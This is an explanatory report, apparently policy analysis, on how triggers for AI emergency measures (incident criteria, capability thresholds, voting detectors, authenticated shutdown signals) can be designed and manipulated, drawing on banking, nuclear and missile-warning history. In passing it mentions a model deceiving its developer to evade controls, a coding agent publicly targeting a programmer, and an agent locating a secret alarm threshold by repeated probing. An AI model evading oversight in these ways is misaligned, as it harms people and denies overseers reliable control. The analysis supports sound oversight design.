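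Regulators still valued the rule, telling GAO that it helped state officials close hopeless banks despite political pressure to keep them open and gave the insurance fund time to find buyers. They also said that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. If so, some banks may have survived because of the rule, and a study of failures would not count them. According to American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels*, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision accepted that the triggers lag and do not prevent losses, but defended them as a consistent way to deal with banks beyond saving. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers, and they generally agreed.

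An AI law would repeat the mistake if it required action only after deaths or losses and left earlier signs to the developer's judgement. Parts of existing law already work this way. As Gomez and colleagues read California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. All four kinds of serious incident in the EU's AI Act also require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. The only provision of SB 53 that clearly applies before any harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

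### Events that count before anyone is hurt

The eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues drew up include a way round this problem. The team wanted to know when an AI incident should lead to an international response, and asked these questions in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it in a field that existing rules exclude, such as military use?
3. Is it on a short list of events that always escalate?
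4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. Has it done a recognised kind of harm, and does the harm reach level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale?
6. Will containing it take several countries?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness found elsewhere?

The short list in question 3 has three entries: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. For these, assessors escalate without waiting for evidence of harm. The team justifies this because there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. For instance, a developer may know that someone has stolen its weights but will not see what the thief does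 with them.

The template is the WHO's list of diseases that governments must always report, which includes smallpox, SARS and any new type of influenza spreading among people. Officials report the first case of any of these without going through the usual four questions about an outbreak.

The comparison is helpful but imperfect. No test can confirm that a developer has lost control of an agent the way a laboratory can confirm smallpox. Notifying the WHO also doesn't commit anyone to declaring an emergency, so a false report does less damage than a false shutdown would. The same list would need much tighter definitions if it triggered a shutdown.

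Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents. An incident could escalate, which meant that it needed international coordination. Otherwise, it could lead to an alert to other countries or drop out.

| Incident | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalated |
| Sexualised images | Users of the Grok chatbot made about 6,700 an hour at the peak, without the subjects' consent | Escalated |
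| Psychological harm | About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalated |
| Influence campaigns | Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalated |
| Poisoned training data | More than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalated |
| Exposed database | Researchers got into Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
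| Hostile coding agent | An agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities stopped it, but nobody confirmed that AI had played a part | Discarded |
| Military targeting | Israel's army reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discarded |
| Missed warning | OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discarded |

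The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events with a clear AI role, such as the espionage case. Even then, someone had to interpret the list, because hackers misusing a product do not clearly fit any of its three entries. The hostile coding agent acted on its own and nobody could identify its operator, yet it led only to an alert.

The escalation of the image and chatbot cases depended heavily on the assessors' judgement. Each image or conversation did too little harm to count alone, so the team assessed the images together and the conversations together, and escalated both cases. But neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm under the severity scale's written descriptions. Two of the five escalations therefore rest on a judgement that the scale does not support. The team treats this as a fault in the scale, which has no good way to score distress or loss of dignity.

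Harm to chatbot users is continuous, so a trigger that acts whenever such harm exists would be on permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses rise above a set tolerance. An AI regulator would watch for an abnormal rise in the rate of harm. It would first need to know the normal rate, and only developers currently have enough data to estimate it.

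The test was small, and the people who wrote the criteria ran it and chose the ten incidents. They acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some incidents differently. Nobody independent decided beforehand which incidents ought to escalate, so the results cannot show how often the criteria are right. The results are better evidence of where a written trigger lacks definitions or data. For example, the Russian campaigns came to light through intelligence work, journalism and outside audits, and monitoring by AI companies would not have revealed them. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary of the work, recommends walking through real incidents to find out who could have seen what, and when.

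Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes defining incidents without a fixed list. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model is safe to release. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. For example, if a developer claimed that its model could not help a non-expert find and exploit security flaws, one amateur using it to do so would be an incident, even if no damage resulted. This definition catches near misses and adapts to each model, but it depends on developers making precise claims, because vague ones are hard to weaken. Someone must also judge whether an event has weakened a claim.

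### Capability thresholds that outsiders cannot check

Many developers already use capability as a trigger for their own precautions, through published "if-then commitments" that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Being unable to rule out a crossing is a poor basis for an automatic rule, which requires a definite answer on whether the threshold has been crossed.

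The thresholds also differ between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording used by three of them. For hacking, OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without help. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model is expected to cause, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped hacking from its thresholds in February 2026, having never settled where that threshold should be.

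Two releases in April 2026 showed the difference a published threshold makes. Testers had both models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic had no threshold to apply. A company without a threshold may still take precautions voluntarily, but outsiders have no published commitment to hold it to.

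Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that any model that completes the attack even once within a fixed computing budget should get stronger safeguards. Both models would have met this threshold. An outsider with access could run the test, and the result would need little interpretation. But the test would be noisy. If a regulator allowed ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail all of them about 35 per cent of the time.

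Thresholds for biological weapons are harder to apply because they rely on words such as "significantly help". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even its lower threshold. It also said that its higher threshold, taken literally, would cover many existing models, and that it would probably rewrite the wording. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. This caution is reasonable for a company, but a government that tied emergency powers to the same words would be relying on the company's reading of them.

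Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, conclude that nobody outside the developer can reliably confirm that a model has crossed a threshold. They base this on the comparison by Anterola and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They add that developers' thresholds commit only the developers, and leave open what a government should do when a model crosses one.

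None of the legal prohibitions surveyed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) takes effect at a set level of capability. Independent testers examine some models before release, but only by agreement with the developer. According to the same survey, they report inconsistent access and have days rather than weeks for testing. The *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) report calls for auditors with deep, secure access to companies' non-public information, who could check both the models and the companies' claims about them. Without such access, a regulator that adopted a capability trigger would have to rely on the developer's own measurements.

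Capability alone is also a poor guide to expected harm, which depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success causes $5 million in damage, for a total of $100 million. If a publicly available model raised the attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 4 per cent, the total would be $600 million. If restricting access cut that $500 million increase by 90 per cent, the model would add $50 million, even though its test score would be the same.

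The calculation needs figures that nobody has measured well. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in losses worldwide each year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar figure they produce depends on it. They describe their other inputs as their own assumptions. An official could not sensibly run this calculation during an emergency, so it is more useful beforehand, for deciding which test result and which kind of release should count. The trigger itself would then depend only on things an auditor can observe.

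## Setting the threshold: false activations and missed emergencies

Once a regulator has chosen what to measure, it has to choose the threshold at which the trigger activates. With any given instrument, lowering the threshold reduces missed emergencies but causes more false activations. A better instrument can reduce both errors.

American tornado forecasters have had to weigh false alarms against missed storms. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, their skill had not changed in recent years, but they had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. This made them more likely to miss a tornado and gave people less time to take cover.

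### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real emergency in any given hour. Suppose also that a very good detector catches 95 per cent of real emergencies and fires wrongly in 0.1 per cent of the hours without one.

A year has 8,760 hours. On average, an emergency is present in 0.876 of them, and the detector catches 0.83. In the remaining hours, it fires wrongly about 8.8 times. Only about 9 per cent of its activations are real, because there are so many hours without an emergency that even a low error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. An official who had heard only that the detector catches 95 per cent of emergencies could easily assume that an alarm was almost certainly right.

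Counting emergencies instead of hours makes the detector look worse. If each emergency lasted ten hours, there would be one about every 11 years, with roughly 100 false activations in between.

The designer could install three such detectors and act only when at least two fire. All three catch a real emergency with probability 0.95³, or 0.857, and exactly two catch it with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 0.135, so the system catches 99.3 per cent of emergencies. The chance that at least two fire wrongly in the same hour is about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million, which amounts to one false activation every 38 years.

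| Rule for acting | Emergencies caught | False activations a year | Share of activations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 per cent | 8.8 | 9 per cent |
| Any one of three | 99.99 per cent | 26 | 3 per cent |
| Two of three | 99.3 per cent | 0.03 | 97 per cent |
| All three | 85.7 per cent | Almost none | Nearly 100 per cent |

Acting when any one of three detectors fires misses fewer emergencies than relying on a single detector but causes more false activations, much as lowering a threshold does. Requiring all three to fire has the opposite effect. Requiring two of the three reduces both errors because it uses more information than a single detector.

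### When detectors make the same mistake

Multiplying 0.001 by 0.001 is valid only if the detectors' errors are independent. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, explain that failures with a common cause break this assumption. Three AI monitors built on the same model, or reading the same log, will often be wrong together.

Suppose that a tenth of each detector's errors have a cause that affects all three. All three would then give false alarms together in 0.01 per cent of hours. The two-of-three rule would produce about 0.9 false activations a year, 34 times as many as before, and the share of activations that are real would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent. The rule would still detect 98.9 per cent of emergencies, almost the same as before. If only one error in a hundred had a common cause, the share of activations that are real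 would still fall to about 88 per cent.

Nearly all the remaining false activations in the first case come from the common causes, so a fourth detector of the same kind would prevent almost none of them. One detector that works on a different principle would help more. The number of alarms can also be misleading. A single fall in prices caused the more than a thousand trading pauses of August 2015, so they were not independent warnings.

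### Deciding whether to act on a doubtful alarm

An alarm that is real only 9 per cent of the time may still justify action. Let p be the probability that an emergency is under way. Let C be the cost of acting when there is no emergency, and L the loss from not acting when there is one. Someone who acts has an expected loss of (1 − p)C from acting needlessly, while someone who waits has an expected loss of pL. Acting is the better choice when

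pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

If C is $50 million and L is $5 billion, the threshold is 50/5,050, or about 1 per cent. The probability of a real emergency when the single detector sounds an alarm is well above that, even though the alarm will be wrong about ten times in eleven.

More drastic measures have a higher threshold. Suppose that throttling an AI model, which means limiting how much work it can do, would cost $50 million if the alarm were false, while shutting it down would cut off hospitals and banks and cost $2 billion. The threshold for a shutdown is 2/(2 + 5), or about 29 per cent, so the same alarm justifies throttling the model but not shutting it down.

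When throttling is also an option, a shutdown is worthwhile only if its extra benefit exceeds its extra cost. If throttling would prevent $3 billion of the $5 billion loss, a shutdown saves another $2 billion in a real emergency and wastes another $1.95 billion in a false one. The probability of a real emergency needed to justify a shutdown then rises to about 49 per cent. If two independent detectors both indicated an emergency, the probability would be well above that threshold. If a tenth of their errors had a common cause, it would be almost exactly 49 per cent, and the official would have no clear reason to prefer either measure.

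American legislators have proposed a range of measures like this. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems. In the article, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that businesses could lose whole workflows overnight, and that officials could cause economic harm by acting too aggressively or without clear standards. Those losses belong in C, and they grow as more businesses depend on one model.

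The rule depends on how common emergencies are, and nobody knows this for AI. If emergencies were ten times rarer than assumed, at 1 in 100,000 hours, the single detector's alarm would be real only 0.94 per cent of the time, just below the line for throttling. No regulator can yet be sure which side of such a line an alarm falls on. The rule also breaks down if L is enormous. If a regulator counts human extinction as a loss of trillions of dollars, the line is so close to zero that almost any alarm justifies almost any measure. That regulator might do better to decide how many false activations a year the public will accept and set the threshold from that.

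### How nuclear reactors vote

Engineers have used voting rules for decades to shut down nuclear reactors. A reactor's protection system inserts the control rods, which stop the chain reaction, when measurements cross set limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a common arrangement for detecting low water. Four switches monitor the water level, two in each of two channels. Either switch can trip its channel, but the rods go in only if both channels trip.

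A single failed switch therefore can neither shut down the reactor nor prevent a shutdown. Staff can also test the equipment while the reactor is running. With the invented detectors, this arrangement would catch 99.5 per cent of emergencies and fire wrongly about once in 29 years. Other reactors use simpler votes. In pressurised-water reactors, designers usually require two of three or two of four channels to agree, according to *Reactor Protection System of PWR Design Analysis*.

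Real reactors still shut down unexpectedly quite often. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* counts 774 unplanned rapid shutdowns, or scrams, at American reactors since 2011, with a peak of 69 in 2013 and an average of 41 a year over the last five full years. The protection system started 460 of the 774 and operators started the other 314. The country has 95 operating reactors, including one that has yet to restart, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. At the recent average, that is about one scram per reactor every two years and four months.

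Many of these shutdowns were not false activations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own count from the reports that plants must file. That count includes rapid shutdowns in response to any unexpected problem, and many such problems are real equipment faults. Neither count separates the shutdowns that prevented damage from those that proved unnecessary.

The cost rule explains why nuclear plants tolerate needless scrams. Reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to full power after a scram. Suppose, for illustration, that a needless shutdown costs $10 million and an accident that nobody stops costs $100 billion. A reactor should then shut down whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.01 per cent, which means acting on quite weak evidence. The cost of a needless shutdown stays low partly because other power stations can make up the missing electricity.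 A government that wanted to set a low threshold for shutting down an AI service could first make sure that the service's most important customers had a substitute.

Common causes of failure also matter in nuclear reactors. The NRC (1998) estimated that the protection systems in reactors designed by Combustion Engineering would fail on about 7 of every million occasions when they were needed, and that common causes accounted for about 99 per cent of these failures. Including an operator who fails to press the manual shutdown button one time in a hundred reduced the estimated chance of failure by only 13 per cent in one group of these reactors and 78 per cent in another. A fully independent backup would have reduced it by 99 per cent, so the button probably shares some equipment with the automatic system.

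Koshy, of the NRC, describes a plant where a voltage spike disabled two of four backup power supplies. The other two were just as vulnerable and kept working by luck. If all four had failed, the plant could have lost all power to its control system.

Engineers can estimate how often reactor protection systems have failures with a common cause. The NRC report *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System* reviewed about 15,000 events from 1984 to 1995 to find the relevant ones. Nobody has a comparable record for AI monitors, so a designer has to guess how many of their errors have a common cause, and ought to guess high.

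### Missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

The American system for detecting a nuclear attack also relies on different kinds of evidence. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and ground radars track the missile. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this a critical cross-check in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They investigated after a series of false alarms at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analysed the signals and passed its results to other command posts.

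Duty officers held a telephone conference when the evidence was doubtful. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,850, of which 147 concerned possible threats to North America. They raised four to a second level, which brings in senior commanders, and never called the third, which includes the president. None of the alarms came from an attack, as expected when attacks are much rarer than odd signals.

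The first of the four, on 3 October 1979, came from an old rocket falling out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that one of three West Coast radars had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. Strictly, the duty officer should have started an emergency call with Brzezinski and the defense secretary. Officers considered the call but did not make it. A rule requiring two of the three radars to agree would also have prevented the call.

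On 9 November 1979, data simulating a massive Soviet attack got into the live warning system. The same false attack appeared at NORAD, the North American air defence command, at the Pentagon, and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, because their screens had one source. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way.

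During the false alarm, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes an account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defense secretary. In that account, an aide woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that officials discovered the mistake when they looked at the satellites' raw data.

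A faulty chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of these zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the command's duty controller had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

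Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed nothing, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts. The independent sensors were working correctly, but the chip corrupted the message after NORAD had analysed their signals. More sensors would not have prevented that. An AI regulator would have the same weakness if three good detectors reported through one faulty dashboard.

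After the first alarm, engineers installed an automatic check to catch a repeat of the error. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, records that the check failed when the error returned on 6 June. The bomber crews started their engines again.

The senators concluded that the system had worked, because people judged the data correctly and did nothing irrevocable. They called starting the bombers' engines prudent. Comparing the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a missed attack supports them up to a point, since starting engines does little harm and is easy to undo, while bombers caught on the ground would be lost.

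*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) warns that putting a person in the loop guarantees little. On 3 June officers had good reason to think the alarm false by 2:28, yet 21 minutes later they raised the alert to the second level, and an airborne command post took off over the Pacific. On 6 June everyone knew the system was producing errors, but the Strategic Air Command still sounded its alert and took 13 minutes to end it after the other posts had finished their conference. Officers followed their checklists even when they did not believe the data, and no checklist had an option for distrusting the screen.

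NORAD removed missile numbers from the test message. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's figures with the sensors' own data before alerting crews. Hart and Goldwater also recommended separating the job of judging whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it. GAO later found that NORAD had dealt with the causes of earlier false reports but that false reports had continued.

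### Petrov's five missiles

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argues that American officials might have reacted more dangerously if relations with Moscow had been worse or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. In the cost rule, tension raises an official's estimate of p before any alarm sounds.

US-Soviet relations were much worse on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, 2001). Shortly after midnight, the satellite system reported five American missiles. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

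Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellite technology, and ground radars that should have detected the missiles some minutes later showed nothing. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken reflected sunlight for rocket exhaust. Forden and colleagues think such errors may be part of the reason the Soviet Union added satellites in a different kind of orbit, since sunlight is much less likely to fool both types at once.

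The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably an exaggeration. At least three levels of command above him would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. But nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. He contributed the knowledge that a real first strike would be enormous, which the computer's algorithm did not take into account.

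### A false alarm that a person caused

On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a missile drill for a real attack. At 8:07 a.m. he sent phones and broadcasters across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to take shelter and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL".

The colleagues of the employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert had understood that it was an exercise, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018). The alert would probably never have gone out if the agency had required a second person's agreement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated and blamed human error and inadequate safeguards, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The FCC advised agencies to stop using the phrase "this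 is not a drill" in drills.

The agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that there was no missile, according to Benton's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. It took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system itself, although staff had realised the mistake very quickly, the FCC found. Each extra minute increased the harm from the error. An agency that prepares and rehearses its cancellation message reduces C, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

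### Whether people stop listening

Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officials to ignore a real one. The best evidence on whether false alarms have this effect comes from tornado warnings. About 75 per cent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019).

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compares tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 onwards in parts of the country with different false-alarm rates. If people learn to ignore warnings, tornadoes should hurt more people where false alarms are more common. Simmons told the Christian Science Monitor that a tornado is more likely to kill in an area with a higher-than-average false-alarm rate, and the newspaper quotes the pair's 2009 work as finding "strong" statistical evidence for the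 effect.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. Neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Other survey research has found that a county's actual rate does predict how people respond, though not what they believe the rate to be.

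Casualty records show what happened to people, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as housing or the time of day when storms arrive. Surveys collect people's own accounts of what they did, but those accounts may not be honest. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms may lead to some deaths, but they do not show that people stop responding altogether, even when three warnings in four are false.

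Forecasters should still consider the cost of false alarms. Simmons and Sutter estimate that sheltering from tornadoes costs Americans $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a year in lost work and leisure. If three quarters of that time is spent on false alarms, false alarms cost roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

A designer can add lost trust to the cost rule. Suppose that one false activation makes people slightly less willing to cooperate in the next real emergency, increasing a $5 billion loss by 1 per cent, or $50 million. If that emergency comes before trust recovers, the total cost of the false activation is $100 million instead of $50 million, and the probability of a real emergency needed to justify throttling rises from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. An alarm that is real 9 per cent of the time still justifies throttling.

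The effect could be stronger for AI. Sheltering from a tornado takes a family perhaps half an hour, while a day without an AI service may cost a company a great deal of money. Besides ignoring the next alarm, companies can lobby the regulator to raise the threshold.

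## Protecting the trigger against manipulation

A company that dislikes a threshold can lobby to raise it, but it is often easier to change the number that reaches the regulator. Outsiders, traders and AI systems may also have reasons to set off a trigger or prevent it from firing, and whoever wrote the rule can rewrite it. The error rates in the previous section are a poor guide to these risks because a person, unlike a faulty sensor, can choose the worst moment to make the trigger fail.

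### Staying just under the line

When a rule becomes stricter at a fixed threshold, cases often pile up on the lenient side, which economists call bunching. To measure it, they use cases further from the threshold to estimate how many would fall near it if nobody adjusted their cases, and then count the excess. According to *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), the method assumes that people move cases in only one direction and by a limited amount, and that the number of cases would otherwise change smoothly across the threshold.

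*Discretion at the Margin* (2026) measures bunching in public purchasing in Colombia. Public bodies there estimate a contract's value before inviting bids, and can use a simpler procedure if the estimate does not exceed a threshold. The study finds 49,631 more purchases just below the threshold than expected (standard error 2,076). This excess makes up 86 per cent of the purchases in that range. The estimated excess stayed between 42,447 and 58,917 across 80 versions of the statistical method.

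Some of the excess may be innocent. In 12,561 cases the estimate equals the threshold exactly, which the law allows, and officials may have rounded. Without those cases, the excess is still 37,070. The study estimates that only 3,536 purchases are missing from above the threshold, so officials who slightly reduced larger contracts probably account for little of the excess. Officials may instead have split large purchases into small ones or spent as much as the limit allowed.

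Thresholds do not always have this effect. *Adults in the room* (2023) found no bunching among small firms that could do without an audit if their operating revenue stayed below a limit. This may be because a firm's revenue comes from sales that customers and banks also record, while a purchasing official writes down an estimate that few others can check. A developer's assessment of the danger of its own model is more like the official's estimate.

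A firm can also delay recording a figure. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had lost about $15 billion on bonds it classed as held to maturity, nearly as much as its entire capital. Accounting rules did not require it to deduct those losses, so its capital ratios looked healthy until shortly before it failed. AI developers have similar control over dates. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to discuss a risky internal model publicly within 30 days of determining that the model falls under the policy, so the company decides when the 30 days start. A regulator could start the clock at an event that is harder to postpone, such as the first use of the model inside the company.

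Drawing the threshold at random makes bunching just below it harder. Suppose a trigger imposes a halt when a danger score reaches 100, and a developer reports 99 every quarter. If the regulator draws a new threshold each quarter, with every value between 80 and 100 equally likely, a score of 99 sets off the trigger 95 per cent of the time and a score of 85 does so 25 per cent of the time. Only a developer that stays below 80 can be sure of avoiding a halt. However, an honest developer with a score of 85 faces a halt about once a year, and a court may ask why the same score led to a halt in March but not in June. The regulator also has to publish each threshold after the quarter ends, or nobody can tell whether an official ignored it.

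A fixed but secret threshold avoids the lottery, but people can find it by trial. If the threshold could be any of 1,000 values, an AI agent that learns after each attempt whether it set off the alarm can find it in ten attempts by halving the range each time. Bunching just below a secret threshold can at least suggest that someone has learned where it is. *Searching for Smurfs* uses bunching to test whether money launderers know the amounts at which banks' systems raise alerts.

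*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) models a tax office that audits firms reporting profits below a cutoff, which differs by class of firm. Firms with higher profits still report profits at the cutoff for their class. But if the office properly verifies the data that determine a firm's class, firms gain nothing by pretending to belong to a more leniently treated one. An AI law with gentler thresholds for research prototypes than for products would need the same check, or developers would call their products prototypes. This would require paying inspectors and giving them access to developers' systems.

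### False signals from outsiders

Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, somebody set off all 156 emergency sirens that Dallas uses to warn of tornadoes. They sounded repeatedly for about an hour and a half, until engineers shut the system down. Residents made about 4,400 calls to the emergency number, and callers waited up to six minutes for an answer. The false alarm delayed help for people with real emergencies. The shutdown also left the city without sirens, so an attacker could use a false alarm to get a warning system turned off before a real emergency.

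On the evening of 25 August 2023, a false stop signal halted about 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-western Poland. Trains were running again within hours and nobody was hurt. Further false signals followed elsewhere in the country over the next few days, and police arrested two Polish men.

In both cases the equipment worked as designed, but the command came from someone with no right to give it. An automatic stop therefore needs an authenticated signal, which lets the receiver check that the sender has the authority to issue it. An AI shutdown would be a more attractive target than a siren, because anyone who could fake the signal could cut off a service that hospitals and banks rely on.

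Authentication will sometimes block a genuine command, for instance when a password has expired or a driver who sees an obstacle on the line can't log in quickly enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a railway needs one genuine emergency stop a year and that a blocked stop costs $100 million. Suppose also that authentication prevents one false stop every two years, each costing $5 million, which saves an average of $2.5 million a year. If it blocks 1 per cent of genuine stops, it costs an average of $1 million a year and is worth having. If it blocks 5 per cent, it costs $5 million a year, twice what it saves. The railway also has to replace old equipment on every train, which can take years.

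Authentication also does not show that the message is true. The Hawaiian employee who sent the false missile alert in 2018 was authorised to send alerts, and a thief with a stolen password would pass the same check. Requiring independent sources to agree helps. If a trigger acts when two of three sensors agree, an attacker has to fake two signals to set it off or silence two sensors to block it. If any one sensor is enough, the attacker has to fake only one but silence all three. If all three must agree, the attacker has to fake three but silence only one. Designers should therefore require more agreement if they fear a malicious shutdown more than a hidden emergency, and less if they fear a hidden emergency more. These numbers hold only if the attacker cannot reach all the sensors through one shared connection.

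### Bonds that convert at a share price

A trader can set off a trigger that depends on a price without faking anything, because buying and selling move the price. The best-studied example is a type of bank bond that turns into shares when the bank is in trouble, reducing its debt when it is least able to pay. If the bonds convert when the bank's share price falls to a set level, they can convert much earlier than under a rule based on the bank's reported capital, and without an official's decision.

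Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang argued in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015) that if a bank's debt converts into shares when its share price falls to a set level, the shares may have no single stable price, because the price also depends on whether investors expect conversion.

A hypothetical bank has 100 shares and $200 of these bonds, which convert to shares if the share price falls to $5. The bank's total value is the combined value of its shares and bonds. If the bonds don't convert, each share is worth the total value minus $200, divided by 100. If they convert, everyone holds shares, and each share is worth the total value divided by the new number of shares.

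| New shares for bondholders | Bank's worth | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $750 | $5.50 | $4.69 | Either price is possible |
| 20 | $650 | $4.50 | $5.42 | Neither price is possible |
| 40 | $750 | $5.50 | $5.36 | Bonds do not convert |
| 40 | $650 | $4.50 | $4.64 | Bonds convert |

With 60 new shares, investors could settle on a price of $5.50, which does not trigger conversion, or $4.69, which does, depending on what they expect one another to do. With 20 new shares, no price is consistent with the outcome it causes, because a price of $4.50 should trigger conversion, but conversion would lift the price to $5.42, which is too high to trigger it.

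Issuing 40 new shares removes the problem, because 40 shares at $5 are worth exactly the $200 that the bondholders give up. Sundaresan and Wang's condition for a single price is that conversion transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders at the trigger. This is hard to arrange because the bond's own value changes with interest rates and with the bank's chance of failing.

When conversion does transfer value, someone has a reason to push the share price. With 60 new shares, bondholders exchange $200 of bonds for shares worth about $281. They could gain by selling the bank's shares until the price falls below $5, and frightened investors might complete the fall by selling too. Unlike the magnet effect, in which people hurry to trade before a halt, this instability can occur even if everyone can trade at any time.

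Using an average price over several weeks would force a manipulator to hold the price down for longer, but it would also delay the trigger in a real crisis. Banks have mostly issued bonds that convert when their capital ratio falls too low, and regulators can often order conversion too. This kind of trigger is harder for traders to manipulate but easier for the bank, which calculates the ratio. It also acts later than a trigger based on market price.

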